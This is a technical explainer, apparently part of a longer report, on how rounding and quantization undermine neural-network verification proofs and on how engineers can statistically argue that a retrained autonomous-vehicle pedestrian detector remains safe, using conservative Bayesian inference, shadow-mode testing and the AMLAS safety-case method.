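The proof is valid for the trained network, but the device rounds its numbers and so computes a different function. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) therefore treats the real-number, 32-bit and integer versions of a network as three different functions. A requirement that holds for one of them can fail for another.

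*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. SoftSign, a nonlinear function that some networks use, divides *x* by |*x*| + 1. In exact arithmetic, a larger *x* never gives a smaller result. In 32-bit arithmetic, 15 gives 0.9375, but 15.0000029 gives 0.9374999 because the computer rounds the divisor from 16.0000029 up to 16.0000038. A verifier that assumes real numbers could correctly prove that SoftSign never decreases, even though it sometimes does on the device.

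Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues call this mismatch the **implementation gap** in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025). Rounding is only one cause. The ONNX file that most verifiers read does not specify the order of operations, and software on the device may use different algorithms for the same convolution depending on the workload. When several processor cores share a sum, the order of the additions can change from one run to the next. The gap can also produce false alarms, because an input that violates a requirement in the real-number network may satisfy it on the device. Engineers should run such an input on the device before changing the network.

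### How the order changes a sum

The order of a 32-bit sum can change its result, as the earlier example with 100,000,000 showed. For whole numbers, this starts at 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, because only even numbers fit just above it:

> (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0
> (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 = 1

In the first line, rounding 16,777,217 to 16,777,216 loses the 1. In 64-bit arithmetic, both orders give 1. All of these are legitimate ways to run the same formula, and the network's parameters don't determine which one a device will use.

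Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, therefore define soundness for the deployed network. A verifier is sound in this sense if it declares a requirement proved only when the following is true:

> For every input *x* in *D* that the device can represent, every output that the device can produce for *x* lies in *S*.

If the device always performs the same operations in the same order, each *x* has only one *z*. It may have several if the order varies between runs, or if a manufacturer installs the network on different processors. The proof then has to cover all of them, however rare. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic does not help, because the proof would still be about the real-number network.

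### When interval bounds cover the device

Many verifiers calculate an interval for each number in the network, as in the layer bounds that engineers can reuse after retraining. They round each lower limit down and each upper limit up. Szász and colleagues prove that the final interval then always contains the exact real-number result. The interval also contains the device's result if the verifier follows the device's order of operations, number format and rounding.

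Suppose the device adds two numbers, each within the verifier's interval for it. After rounding, the device's total cannot be less than the sum of the two lower limits, rounded down, or more than the sum of the two upper limits, rounded up. The total therefore lies within the verifier's interval for it, and the same reasoning applies to every later addition.

The guarantee no longer holds if the verifier and the device add numbers in different orders. A verifier that calculates (1 + 1) + 2²⁴ never has to round, so its interval is the single number 16,777,218. A device that calculates (2²⁴ + 1) + 1 rounds away each 1 and gets 16,777,216, which is outside the interval.

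A verifier could in principle find the orders that give the lowest and highest results and follow those. But there are more than 34 million ways to add just ten numbers two at a time, and sorting the numbers does not reliably find the extremes:

| Numbers added to 2²⁴ | Exact total | Smallest first | Largest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2²⁴ + 2 | 2²⁴ + 2 | 2²⁴ |
| 1.25, 1.25 and 1.25 | 2²⁴ + 3.75 | 2²⁴ + 4 | 2²⁴ + 6 |

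Adding the largest number first gives the lower result for one set and the higher result for the other. Szász and colleagues suspect that there is no efficient general way to find the lowest and highest results. They also show that more elaborate verifiers have the same weakness, because for a plain sum of constants these verifiers' methods reduce to interval arithmetic or something close to it.

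### Networks designed to mislead verifiers

Szász and colleagues then tested existing verifiers on handwritten-digit classifiers that they had built to behave differently in different computing environments. One classifier scored 98.11% in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, running on a graphics processor, scored 0.11% when it handled one image at a time and 98.11% when it handled ten at once.

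Szász and colleagues ran ten configurations of eight verifiers on four kinds of hidden behaviour, using 100 images each time. A verifier that covered every environment would have certified none of the images. All ten configurations detected one of the behaviours. Four detected another, which the researchers attributed to luck. All ten missed the other two, although one of those behaviours never appeared in any of the eight environments where they ran the networks.

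The verifiers worked as intended, but they analysed the real-number network and had no description of the device. Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should be prepared for every order of operations, because users can rarely list the orders that a complicated system might use. That standard is demanding, and they accept that practical verifiers will have to make strong assumptions about the device. A car manufacturer can justify such assumptions more easily than a data centre operator can, because it chooses the processor and the software.

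### How much ordinary rounding matters

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined how rounding affects proofs about both specially built networks and normal ones. Results from the specially built networks do not show how often rounding spoils a proof about a normal one. The experiments used an existing program that issues a certificate for an image, guaranteeing that the network gives the same answer for every other image within a given distance. This program calculates exactly and its code has been formally verified, so a false certificate had to come from rounding in the network.

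For three normally trained 32-bit networks, Murray found false certificates only at distances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. The standard tests for these networks use distances from 0.141 to 0.3, at least 70,000 times larger. At those distances, a search found no false certificate for any test image. With 16-bit arithmetic, false certificates appeared at distances of up to about 0.009, much closer to those used in the standard tests.

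Murray then deliberately altered the parameters of the same networks. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the program still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at the standard distance. For 24 of those, the search found a nearby image that the 32-bit network classified differently. The search also refuted 204 of the certificates issued for the second network (2.5%) and 370 of those issued for the third (7.9%).

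A modest safety margin can cover the small error from ordinary 32-bit rounding, provided engineers calculate a bound on that error. But 8-bit arithmetic changed so many answers in Rane's conversions that a proof about the real-number network is weak evidence about an 8-bit device.

Rounding errors are a security risk when a manufacturer buys a network from a supplier, because someone may have chosen parameters that make the errors much larger than usual. A proof about the real-number network would not reveal this. Running the normal tests on the device would expose a collapse in accuracy to 0.11%, but Murray's altered digit classifier would probably pass them. A network can also behave well on one processor and badly on another, so the manufacturer would have to test again after changing the processor, the software library or the number of images processed at once, even if the parameters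 stayed the same.

### Error bounds that hold for any order

Szász and colleagues did not propose a verifier that is sound for deployed networks. Murray's certifier provides one for 32-bit networks under standard floating-point rules. It uses a long-established limit on the rounding error in a sum, which holds whatever the order of the additions. Leaving aside a tiny correction for numbers very close to zero, the limit for *n* terms is:

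> error ≤ ((1 + *u*)ⁿ − 1) × (sum of the terms' sizes, ignoring their signs)

Here *u* is the largest relative error in one rounding, which is 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit numbers. For 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, the sizes add up to 33,554,433 and the limit is about 6. The exact answer is 1, so the device's answer must lie between about −5 and 7. That range includes 0, the answer the device gets if it adds in the order that loses the 1.

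The certifier applies this limit one layer at a time. Each layer can amplify the error it receives, and it adds some rounding error of its own. Murray also checks that no number becomes too large for the format. The certifier then accepts an image if:

> gap on the device − ℓ × distance − rounding error at the image − rounding error nearby > 0

The gap is the difference between the top class's score and another class's score, and the condition must hold for every other class. The Lipschitz constant ℓ limits how fast the gap can change in the real-number network. Rounding error appears twice because the certifier compares the device's output for the original image with its output for any nearby image. Suppose the gap is 1, ℓ is 2 and the distance between the images is 0.3. If the two rounding errors are at most 0.05 and 0.06, the result is 1 − 2 × 0.3 − 0.05 − 0.06 = 0.29, and the certifier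 accepts the image. If the errors could be as large as 0.2 and 0.25, the result would be −0.05, and the certifier would not accept the image.

The extra terms reduce the number of images that the certifier can accept:

| Test data | Exact arithmetic assumed | 32-bit rounding covered | Covered, with extra measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
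| Particle collisions (HIGGS) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The extra measurements come from running the same network in 64-bit arithmetic before release, which gives tighter limits on the 32-bit errors.

The loss on CIFAR-10 is much larger because rounding error grows with the size of the input. By the measure Murray uses, a CIFAR-10 input is about 207 times as large as the distance to be certified. For a set of handwritten characters, the ratio was 35, and a network with the same structure lost only 1.16 percentage points. A camera image contains far more values than a CIFAR-10 photograph, so the loss for a pedestrian detector could be even greater.

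The method takes between 2 and 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, after an initial calculation for each network that takes from a few seconds to about three minutes. Engineers would have to repeat that calculation after retraining. Murray compared the certifier with GPUPoly, an earlier verifier that also allows for rounding. On CIFAR-10, the share of images that GPUPoly both classified correctly and certified fell from 41.26% to 3.00% once it allowed for 32-bit rounding, even though the comparison undercounted that rounding. With Murray's certifier and the extra measurements, the share fell from 35.95% to 27.52%.

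Neither tool certified anything in 16-bit arithmetic. Murray's theory also does not cover merged operations or the special arithmetic of accelerators, which are common in embedded products. The certifier does not handle networks with convolution layers. Murray checked the mathematics with a proof assistant, but the program has not been checked this way.

### Fixing the order, or trying every input

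If a device always uses one known order of operations, a verifier can follow that order and compute sound interval bounds. To keep the order fixed, engineers need to control the compiler settings, the division of work between cores and any automatic choice of algorithm. The most detailed of Valot and colleagues' four levels of description includes the information needed for this verification, because it specifies the order and the rounding on the hardware. Fixing the order makes the device somewhat slower, and a new compiler version may require a new proof.

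Engineers could also try to verify the program's source code, which specifies the order of operations much more fully than an ONNX file does. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network C code, from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers gave the correct verdict in 11% of cases and a wrong one in 3%, so roughly one verdict in five was wrong. The verifiers could not reliably check more than one layer at a time, and giving them explicit code for the mathematical functions made little difference.

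*Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) describes a much simpler approach for networks with only a few inputs. The device first rounds each sensor reading to one of a limited number of values, and engineers then run the actual implementation on every possible combination. If the implementation always gives the same output for the same input, the result is exact and requires no analysis of rounding errors in the network's arithmetic. Five inputs with 20 values each give 3.2 million combinations. At one millisecond per combination, the check would take less than an hour, so engineers could repeat it after every retraining. The coarser readings must still be accurate enough for the product, and the method is impractical for camera images because they have too many inputs.

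Jia and Rinard showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) that rounding could invalidate the results of two verifiers. They wrote that users who wanted sound results had few choices at the time.

### Why integers make the problem easier

Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a promising alternative. Like 8-bit quantization, it adds whole numbers, so the order of addition does not change the result as long as no running total overflows.

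If a device kept its running total in 8 bits and replaced anything above 127 with 127, then calculating 100 + 100 − 100 from left to right would give 27, while subtracting before adding the second 100 would give 100. Processors usually avoid this by keeping the total in 32 bits. The largest possible product of two signed 8-bit numbers is 16,384, so 32 bits can always hold the sum of up to 131,071 products.

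The device must round when it converts the total back to 8 bits. The error is at most half a step if it rounds to the nearest step, and less than one step if it always rounds down. Engineers can calculate a limit in either case, but they have to know which routine the device uses, as Shin's comparisons between processors showed.

### Verifying the 8-bit network directly

Instead of proving something about the real-number network and then allowing for rounding, engineers can verify the integer network itself. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, do this with integer programming, which searches for whole numbers that satisfy a set of inequalities. If *v* is a value before rounding and *y* is the whole number after it, rounding to the nearest becomes:

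> *y* − *v* ≤ 0.5 and *v* − *y* < 0.5

For *v* = 12.7, only *y* = 13 satisfies both. For a device that rounds 12.7 down to 12, engineers could instead constrain *v* − *y* to be at least 0 and less than 1. The solver then looks for an input that violates the safety requirement. If it proves that none exists, the requirement holds for the integer network.

Integer programming alone is slow. On a network with 1,024 neurons, it failed to finish 97 of 100 problems within five minutes each. Huang and colleagues therefore calculate bounds first, which can settle easy cases and simplify the rest. They also search directly for violations. Adding the bounds cut the number of unfinished problems to 16, and adding the search cut it to 15.

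With 30 minutes per problem, they tried to prove that small changes to every pixel of a handwritten digit could not change the answer. The sizes of the changes are on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255:

| Neurons | Change per pixel | Proved | Violation found | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | up to 4 | 96% | 2% | 0% |
| 512 | up to 4 | 90% | 2% | 8% |
| 1,024 | up to 4 | 88% | 1% | 11% |
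| 100 | up to 8 | 89% | 9% | 0% |
| 512 | up to 8 | 41% | 8% | 51% |
| 1,024 | up to 8 | 16% | 2% | 82% |

Some rows add up to less than 100%, presumably because the network had already misclassified a few images. Using 20 processor threads improved efficiency by less than 10%.

Huang and colleagues model the integer arithmetic of PyTorch, a widely used program for training neural networks. A car's processor may round differently, so the manufacturer would have to model its own device's arithmetic. The whole pedestrian detector is again too large to verify.

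In *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) prove that finding a violation of linear requirements is NP-complete for quantized networks, the same complexity class as for networks with exact arithmetic. No efficient general method is known for either. An earlier result by Henzinger and colleagues led many people to think that quantization itself made verification harder. Alsmann and colleagues trace the extra difficulty to requirements that can refer to individual bits, in a setting where the number format is chosen separately from the network. These complexity results concern only the worst case. In practice, Huang and colleagues left more problems unresolved for quantized networks than for the originals.

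### Adding a rounding bound to an existing proof

A manufacturer can keep an existing proof about the real-number network if it also proves a limit on the quantization error that is smaller than the proof's safety margin. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026), published in November, presents a new way to calculate such limits. The method uses zonotopes, geometric shapes that record how different numbers depend on the same sources of uncertainty. A slower version adds constraints that exclude impossible values.

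They tested it on ten ACAS Xu networks with 6, 8 and 10 bits, and compared it with the symbolic method in an earlier tool, QEBVerif. The table gives the average width of the calculated range for the difference between the original and quantized outputs, so smaller numbers are better:

| Each input can vary by | Zonotopes | Zonotopes with constraints | QEBVerif's symbolic method |
|---|---|---|---|
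| ±0.012 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| ±0.023 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 14.9 |
| ±0.051 | 175.0 | 111.9 | 74.0 |
| ±0.102 | 1,108.4 | 705.6 | 435.0 |

All three methods took less than a second on average, and plain zonotopes took a few milliseconds. But the ranges become far wider as the region grows. In one of the larger regions, the zonotope results differed by less than 0.3% between 6-bit and 10-bit networks, although the 10-bit steps are 16 times finer. So most of the width there must come from the method's approximations rather than from quantization.

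Engineers could divide a large region into small boxes and check each one, but the computing time rises quickly. If each of the five inputs ranged over one unit, covering the region would take about 147 million boxes of the size in the first row. At the measured speeds, checking them one after another would take about 41 hours with plain zonotopes and 160 days with constraints, and the manufacturer would have to repeat the checks after each retraining.

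## How far the safe operation of the old version supports the new one

Nobody can yet prove a whole pedestrian detector safe, so a manufacturer will want to use the miles its customers have already driven as evidence. Suppose its cars have driven 300 million miles without a death, and its engineers then install a retrained detector. Strigini, in *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, says it seems "crazy" to treat an upgraded car as having no experience. It is harder to work out how much evidence the old miles provide that the new version is safe.

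### How many miles without a failure are enough

Let *p* be the probability of failure in one trial, which could be a mile of driving or one wheelchair user to detect. If the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For confidence *C* that the failure probability is below *p*, engineers need enough trials to make this chance no greater than 1 − *C*:

> (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*

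For small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is very close to −*p*, so this becomes:

> *n* ≥ −ln(1 − *C*) ÷ *p*

To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below *p*, engineers need about 3 ÷ *p* trials in a row without a failure, because −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3. For 99% confidence, they need about 4.6 ÷ *p*. For example, to show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than 4% of wheelchair users, they would need it to find 75 in a row.

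Because road deaths are rare, it takes a great deal of driving to show that self-driving cars cause no more of them than human drivers do. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, starts from the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years. If deaths do occur, the cars would have to drive further. If their death rate equalled the human rate, estimating it to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet.

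Now suppose the manufacturer updates the cars every three months and restarts the count each time. Its 100 cars drive about 5.5 million miles between updates. Even if there are no deaths, the manufacturer can conclude only that the death rate is below 55 per 100 million miles, 50 times the human rate. To complete 275 million miles before the next update, the manufacturer would need about 5,000 cars driving nonstop.

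The manufacturer can add up the miles of successive versions only if every mile has the same failure probability, as the rule assumes. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, describe one possible defence of this assumption. If a separate, conventional safety system stops the car whenever the network makes a dangerous mistake, the overall failure rate may stay roughly constant while the network changes. But a retrained network may make different mistakes, and the safety system may handle some of them less well.

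In this rule, 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p* means that a car with failure rate *p* would have had at most a 5% chance of driving that far without a death. It does not mean that there is a 95% probability that the rate is below *p*. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) stress this difference in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. It matters when engineers combine the old record with other beliefs.

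### The argument from the old version to the new one

To give the new version credit for the old miles, engineers can argue as follows:

1. The old version's failure rate was below *p*.
2. The new version is no worse than the old one.
3. The new version will work in the same conditions.
4. Therefore the new version's failure rate is below *p*.

The old record supports the first premise, but it describes the whole car and its driver. If the detector gets worse, drivers may not be able to make up for all the extra misses.

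The second premise needs separate evidence, because retraining can add new errors even when average accuracy improves. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, avoids the problem by accepting past operation as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, consider this too strict. They argue that small changes rarely make a system much less reliable, so the old version's record is still relevant, although it is hard to say how much weaker it is as evidence for the new one.

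The third premise can fail even if nobody changes the network. Suppose a car causes 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles on quiet roads and 5 on busy city streets at night. If 5% of its miles are on those streets, its overall rate is about 0.7. If that share grows to 20%, the overall rate rises to 1.4, which is above the human rate. In a famous case, engineers reused the navigation unit of the Ariane 4 rocket in Ariane 5. The belief that the new rocket would be no more demanding on the unit turned out to be wrong, as Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) recount in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*.

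In *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, Popov (2025) objects to describing a car by a single failure rate. He proposes estimating a separate rate for each kind of driving condition from the whole fleet's data, then combining those rates according to where each car actually drives. A manufacturer could then warn or recall only the cars whose combined rate exceeds the limit. Popov could not find public accident data detailed enough to test the method, so his examples are invented.

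### A simple bound on the confidence that carries over

The following is a **simple illustration**. Suppose the engineers are 95% confident that the old version's failure rate was below *p*, and 90% confident that the new version is no worse. The conditions stay the same. The new version can exceed *p* only if at least one of these two beliefs is false. The probability of that is at most 5% + 10% = 15%, so:

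> confidence that the new version's rate is below *p* ≥ 1 − 0.05 − 0.10 = 85%

The figure is at least 85% however the two doubts are related. It would be at least 85.5% if they were independent, and at least 90% if the old version could exceed *p* only when the new one was also worse. The engineers cannot use the 95% from the failure-free rule as an input, because both inputs have to be probabilities that they assign to the beliefs themselves.

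Doubts add up over a series of updates. With 10% doubt about each update, the guaranteed confidence falls to 75% after the second and 65% after the third. If the engineers could reduce the doubt to 1% per update, the guaranteed confidence would take ten updates to fall to 85%.

This bound does not limit how dangerous the new version could be in the other 15% of cases. It also does not use any miles that the new version has driven.

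### Conservative Bayesian inference

In Bayesian inference, engineers begin with a **prior**, which assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates before testing, and then update those probabilities using the test results. They must give a probability for every possible rate, but they rarely have good reasons for such detail. When there are few or no failures, an arbitrary choice of prior can determine the result.

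With **conservative Bayesian inference**, the engineers state only the beliefs they can defend, such as "we are 90% confident that the rate is below this value". The method then considers every prior that fits those statements and uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a manufacturer is 90% confident before road testing that its cars are at least 100 times safer than human drivers. It wants 95% confidence that they are at least as safe as human drivers. The worst case puts the remaining 10% of the probability on a rate just above the human one. A much more dangerous car would probably have killed someone during a long test, whereas a car just above the limit has a fair chance of passing. After 69 million miles without a death, the calculation is:

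| Possible failure rate | Probability before the test | Chance of no deaths in 69 million miles | First figure × second | Probability after the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times below the human rate | 90% | 99.3% | 0.893 | 95% |
| Just above the human rate | 10% | 47.1% | 0.047 | 5% |

The last column divides each product by the sum of the two. The manufacturer therefore needs 69 million miles instead of 275 million. If its confidence before testing were 10%, it would need 476 million. In either case, the manufacturer could not show with any number of miles that the cars are more than 100 times safer than human drivers, because it stated no belief about rates below that level.

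### Replacing a system with one thought to be better

Littlewood and his co-authors extended the method to two systems, an old one and a newer design that might replace it. They had in mind equipment such as a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system. The assessor gives an upper limit for the old system's failure probability, their confidence in that limit, and their confidence that the new system is no worse. The method then calculates the highest expected failure probability for the new system that these beliefs allow, where "expected" means the average over all the possibilities.

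In one example, the assessor is 99% confident that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands and 90% confident that the new one is no worse. The 1% and 10% doubts could add up to 11%, so these beliefs justify only 89% confidence that the new system meets the old limit. They also don't rule out that the new system fails on every demand if it misses that limit, so its worst-case expected failure probability before testing is about 11%.

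Even ten successful tests make such a system very unlikely. The first column of results below shows the effect of further tests. The other two add a belief that the old system may be perfect, meaning that it never fails:

| Successful tests of the new system | No belief in perfection | 50% confidence in perfection | 95% confidence in perfection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0051 | 0.0047 | 0.0042 |
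| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.00036 | 0.000061 |
| 10,000 | 0.0010 | 0.000037 | 0.0000061 |

Unless the assessor believes that the system might be perfect, the result never falls below 1 in 1,000. The assessor's statements allow for the possibility that the old system fails exactly once in 1,000 demands and the new one is exactly as good, and further tests cannot rule this out. A simple shutdown system might conceivably be perfect, but the pedestrian detector is not, because it misses 1.5% of its test cases. The car manufacturer could therefore use such a belief only for a separate, simple safety system. For the detector, the manufacturer would have to give more detail about how good the old version might be.

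Littlewood and colleagues also warn that using the old system's probabilities as the prior for the new one can be too optimistic, even though it may seem cautious to an assessor who is certain that the new system is no worse.

A made-up example shows why. Suppose the old system fails either once in 100 demands or once in 10,000, and the two rates are equally likely. If the new system has the same two possible rates, 1,000 successful tests practically rule out the higher one, and the expected failure probability is about 0.0001. Now suppose the engineers have improved the bad case, so the new system fails either once in 1,000 demands or once in 10,000. The new system is certainly no worse than the old one, but if it fails once in 1,000 demands, it still has a 37% chance of passing all 1,000 tests. The tests therefore do not rule out that rate, and the expected failure probability is about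 0.00036. The shortcut would give 0.0001, less than a third of that.

### When a better record lowers confidence

Salako, Strigini and Zhao applied the method to vehicles, using a limit of 1 death per 100 million miles. In their example, the manufacturer is 90% confident that each version is 100 times better than this limit and 95% confident that the new version is no worse than the old one. Without using the old version at all, it would need 75.5 million miles without a death to be 95% confident in the new one. The table below is a **calculation from their formula** and gives the number of miles when the manufacturer does use the old version's record:

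| Miles by the old version without a death | Miles the new version must drive without a death |
|---|---|
| Very few | 81 million |
| 75.5 million | 51 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 7.55 billion | 87 million |

More experience with the old version helps at first, but beyond about 460 million miles it becomes harmful. After 7.55 billion miles, the manufacturer is worse off than if it had ignored the old version. This happens because the manufacturer has a 5% doubt about the new version and has not said how that doubt relates to the old version's safety. In the worst case, the doubt applies when the old version is almost perfect and the new version is just over the limit. The longer the old version drives without a death, the better this case fits the record.

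Salako and colleagues agree that experience would not normally support such an odd belief, but the manufacturer's statements do not rule it out. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, rule it out with a stronger assumption called **unconditional improvement**. It means that the probability that the new version is no worse than the old one is the same whatever the old version's true failure rate is. Under this assumption, better evidence about the old version cannot count against the new one.

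They solved the case in which the old version has an extremely long record without failures. The result has the same form as the table with two possible rates, except that the confidence in improvement replaces the manufacturer's original 90% confidence in its cars. If the manufacturer is 95% confident in the improvement, it starts with 95% confidence in the new version before any road testing. If a regulator required only 95% confidence, the manufacturer could in theory skip road testing. To reach 99%, the new version would have to drive about 167 million miles, compared with 242 million without the old record.

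But no amount of safe operation by the old version can raise the starting figure above 95%, so the case for the new version depends on how well the engineers can justify their confidence in the improvement.

The later work also considers a more modest claim than that a rate is extremely low. Strigini suggests estimating how likely the cars are to avoid a death over a limited period, then using each safe period to justify a longer one. This would suit a manufacturer that releases updates in stages. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a general formula for the worst case. If a manufacturer is 90% confident that its cars practically never cause a death, and they then drive any number of miles without one, the formula gives at least a 97.4% chance that they will drive the same distance again without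 one. Salako and Muhammad point out that engineers must repeat the calculation for each claim, because a prior that is cautious for one claim may not be cautious for another. They also note that even small links between successive failures can change the results considerably.

### What could justify "no worse" for a retrained network

Unconditional improvement is easiest to defend when engineers leave the old system unchanged and add an independent safety monitor that can stop the car. The new system still handles every dangerous situation that the old one handled, so its failures are a subset of the old system's failures. Some doubt remains because the monitor could cause problems of its own.

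Retraining does not guarantee that the new version is no worse than the old one. Its purpose is similar to that of repairing a fault in ordinary software, which Salako and colleagues also accept as a possible basis for confidence that a new version is no worse. They would limit that confidence according to how often similar repairs have made a system less reliable.

A manufacturer could examine its own updates in this way, but it would need a long history. If none of its last 20 updates made the detector worse, it could conclude from the failure-free rule only that fewer than about 14% of such updates do so, at 95% confidence. Lowering that figure to 5% would take 59 harmless updates in a row, all made in much the same way. Some updates it counts as harmless may also have caused rare failures that nobody noticed. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had quantified such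 a belief.

Another option is to keep the old network in the car and brake if either version detects a pedestrian. The engineers can then claim that the pair misses no pedestrian whom the old version would have detected. But the car has to run two networks, and it brakes for the false alarms of both. Unnecessary braking is also dangerous.

Engineers can also replace "no worse" with something they can measure. Every failure of the new version is either one that the old version shared or a new one. Therefore:

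> new version's failure rate ≤ old version's failure rate + rate of new failures

If the old version's failure rate is at most 0.5 per 100 million miles and the limit is 1.09, the engineers can allow up to 0.59 new failures per 100 million miles. If the old version's rate could be as high as 1.0, they can allow only 0.09. To measure the rate of new failures, they have to run both versions in the same situations.

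### Comparing the versions in simulation and on the road

Simulation is the cheapest way to compare the old and new versions. Zhao and colleagues report that by 2020 Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads and simulated more than 10 billion. Engineers can give both versions the same simulated encounter and include difficult situations far more often than a car would normally meet them. A version that does well in these simulations should do at least as well on ordinary roads.

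This argument depends on two conditions that Salako and colleagues set out for stress tests in general. Each type of situation must be as difficult in the test as on the road, and the engineers must know which types are difficult. The first condition may not hold in simulation, where pedestrians may be easier or harder for a network to recognise than real ones. The second may not hold after retraining, which can change which types are difficult. For example, the old detector missed wheelchair users only slightly more often than other pedestrians, so its engineers had little reason to include extra wheelchair users in a stress test. After the first retraining, the detector missed three times as many wheelchair users.

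**Silent running**, also called shadow mode, tests the new version on real roads instead. The new version runs in customers' cars and receives the same camera images as the old one, but only the old version controls the brakes. The car records when the two disagree. Since the new version runs on the car's own processor, this also tests the 8-bit copy that customers would use.

The engineers need to examine only the images on which the two versions disagree, and decide which version was right. If both find a pedestrian, or both miss one, the new version is no worse in that case. This makes very large comparisons practical. If 100,000 cars each drive 30 miles a day, they cover 300 million miles in 100 days. If there are no serious new failures in that distance, the rate of such failures is below 1 per 100 million miles, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 0.09 per 100 million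 miles, the cars would have to drive for about three years without such a failure.

Deciding which errors are serious takes a good deal of work. A retrained detector will almost certainly miss some pedestrians whom the old one found, but most of those misses would not cause a collision. The engineers have to judge what would have happened if the new version had been in control, probably by simulation. They cannot observe this directly because the old version's braking affects every later image. Comparing the two versions also does not reveal pedestrians whom both missed, although sudden braking by the driver may point to some of them.

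Statisticians have not fully worked out how to combine such evidence with the old version's record. Littlewood and colleagues left the case of two versions running side by side to future work.

### Why rare failures are the hardest to compare

Engineers can also use the failure-free rule to work out how far they must drive to encounter something rare. For a 95% chance of at least one encounter, they need three times the average distance between encounters. Suppose a car comes upon a person lying in the road at night once in every 10 million miles. A silent run of 5 million miles has only a 39% chance of including such an encounter, and a 95% chance would require 30 million miles.

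Suppose the old version always detects these people, the new version never does, and every miss is fatal. The new version would cause 10 deaths per 100 million miles from this situation alone, about nine times the human rate from all causes. Yet it could pass the test on 10,000 night cases and complete the short silent run without disagreeing with the old version about any of these people.

A serious objection to counting the old version's record as evidence for the new one is that the new version's tests may leave out rare hazards. In 300 million miles, the old version would have met about 30 people lying in the road, so its record is evidence that it can detect them. If the new version's tests include no such people, the manufacturer would be assuming, without having checked, that the new version can detect them too.

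The manufacturer can reduce this risk by saving the images from those 30 encounters and running every new version on them. But even if the new version detects all 30 people, its true miss rate could be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence. That could mean 0.95 deaths per 100 million miles, almost as many as human drivers cause in all situations together. To get stronger evidence, the manufacturer would have to stage many more such encounters on a test track or in simulation.

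## Updating the safety case in proportion to the change

The safety case for the pedestrian detector includes test results, road records and arguments about how engineers chose the limits on missed pedestrians, why the training images suit the task and how the rest of the car handles the detector's mistakes. After each retraining, the manufacturer must decide which of these arguments to re-examine. Re-examining all of them would be slow and expensive, but skipping the wrong one could leave a dangerous change unnoticed.

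### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS, a method Hawkins and colleagues published in 2021, divides the safety case for a trained network into six stages. Each stage has a template with a main claim, supporting claims and places for evidence. Engineers fill in their product's details and record the context and assumptions each claim depends on.

| Stage | What engineers have to show | For the pedestrian detector |
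|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Which of the product's safety requirements the network must meet, and in what conditions | Find pedestrians at night in time for the car to brake |
| 2. Requirements | That measurable requirements for the network capture those of the product | Miss at most 2% of all pedestrians and 4% of wheelchair users |
| 3. Data | That the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Enough correctly labelled night images of every kind of pedestrian |
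| 4. Learning | That the type of network, its settings and the training process are suitable | Records of how engineers trained and selected the network |
| 5. Verification | That the network meets each requirement on data its developers have not seen, or that a proof shows it does | Results on the 10,000 test cases |
| 6. Deployment | That the requirements still hold when the network runs in the product | Tests of the 8-bit network and the brakes in the car |

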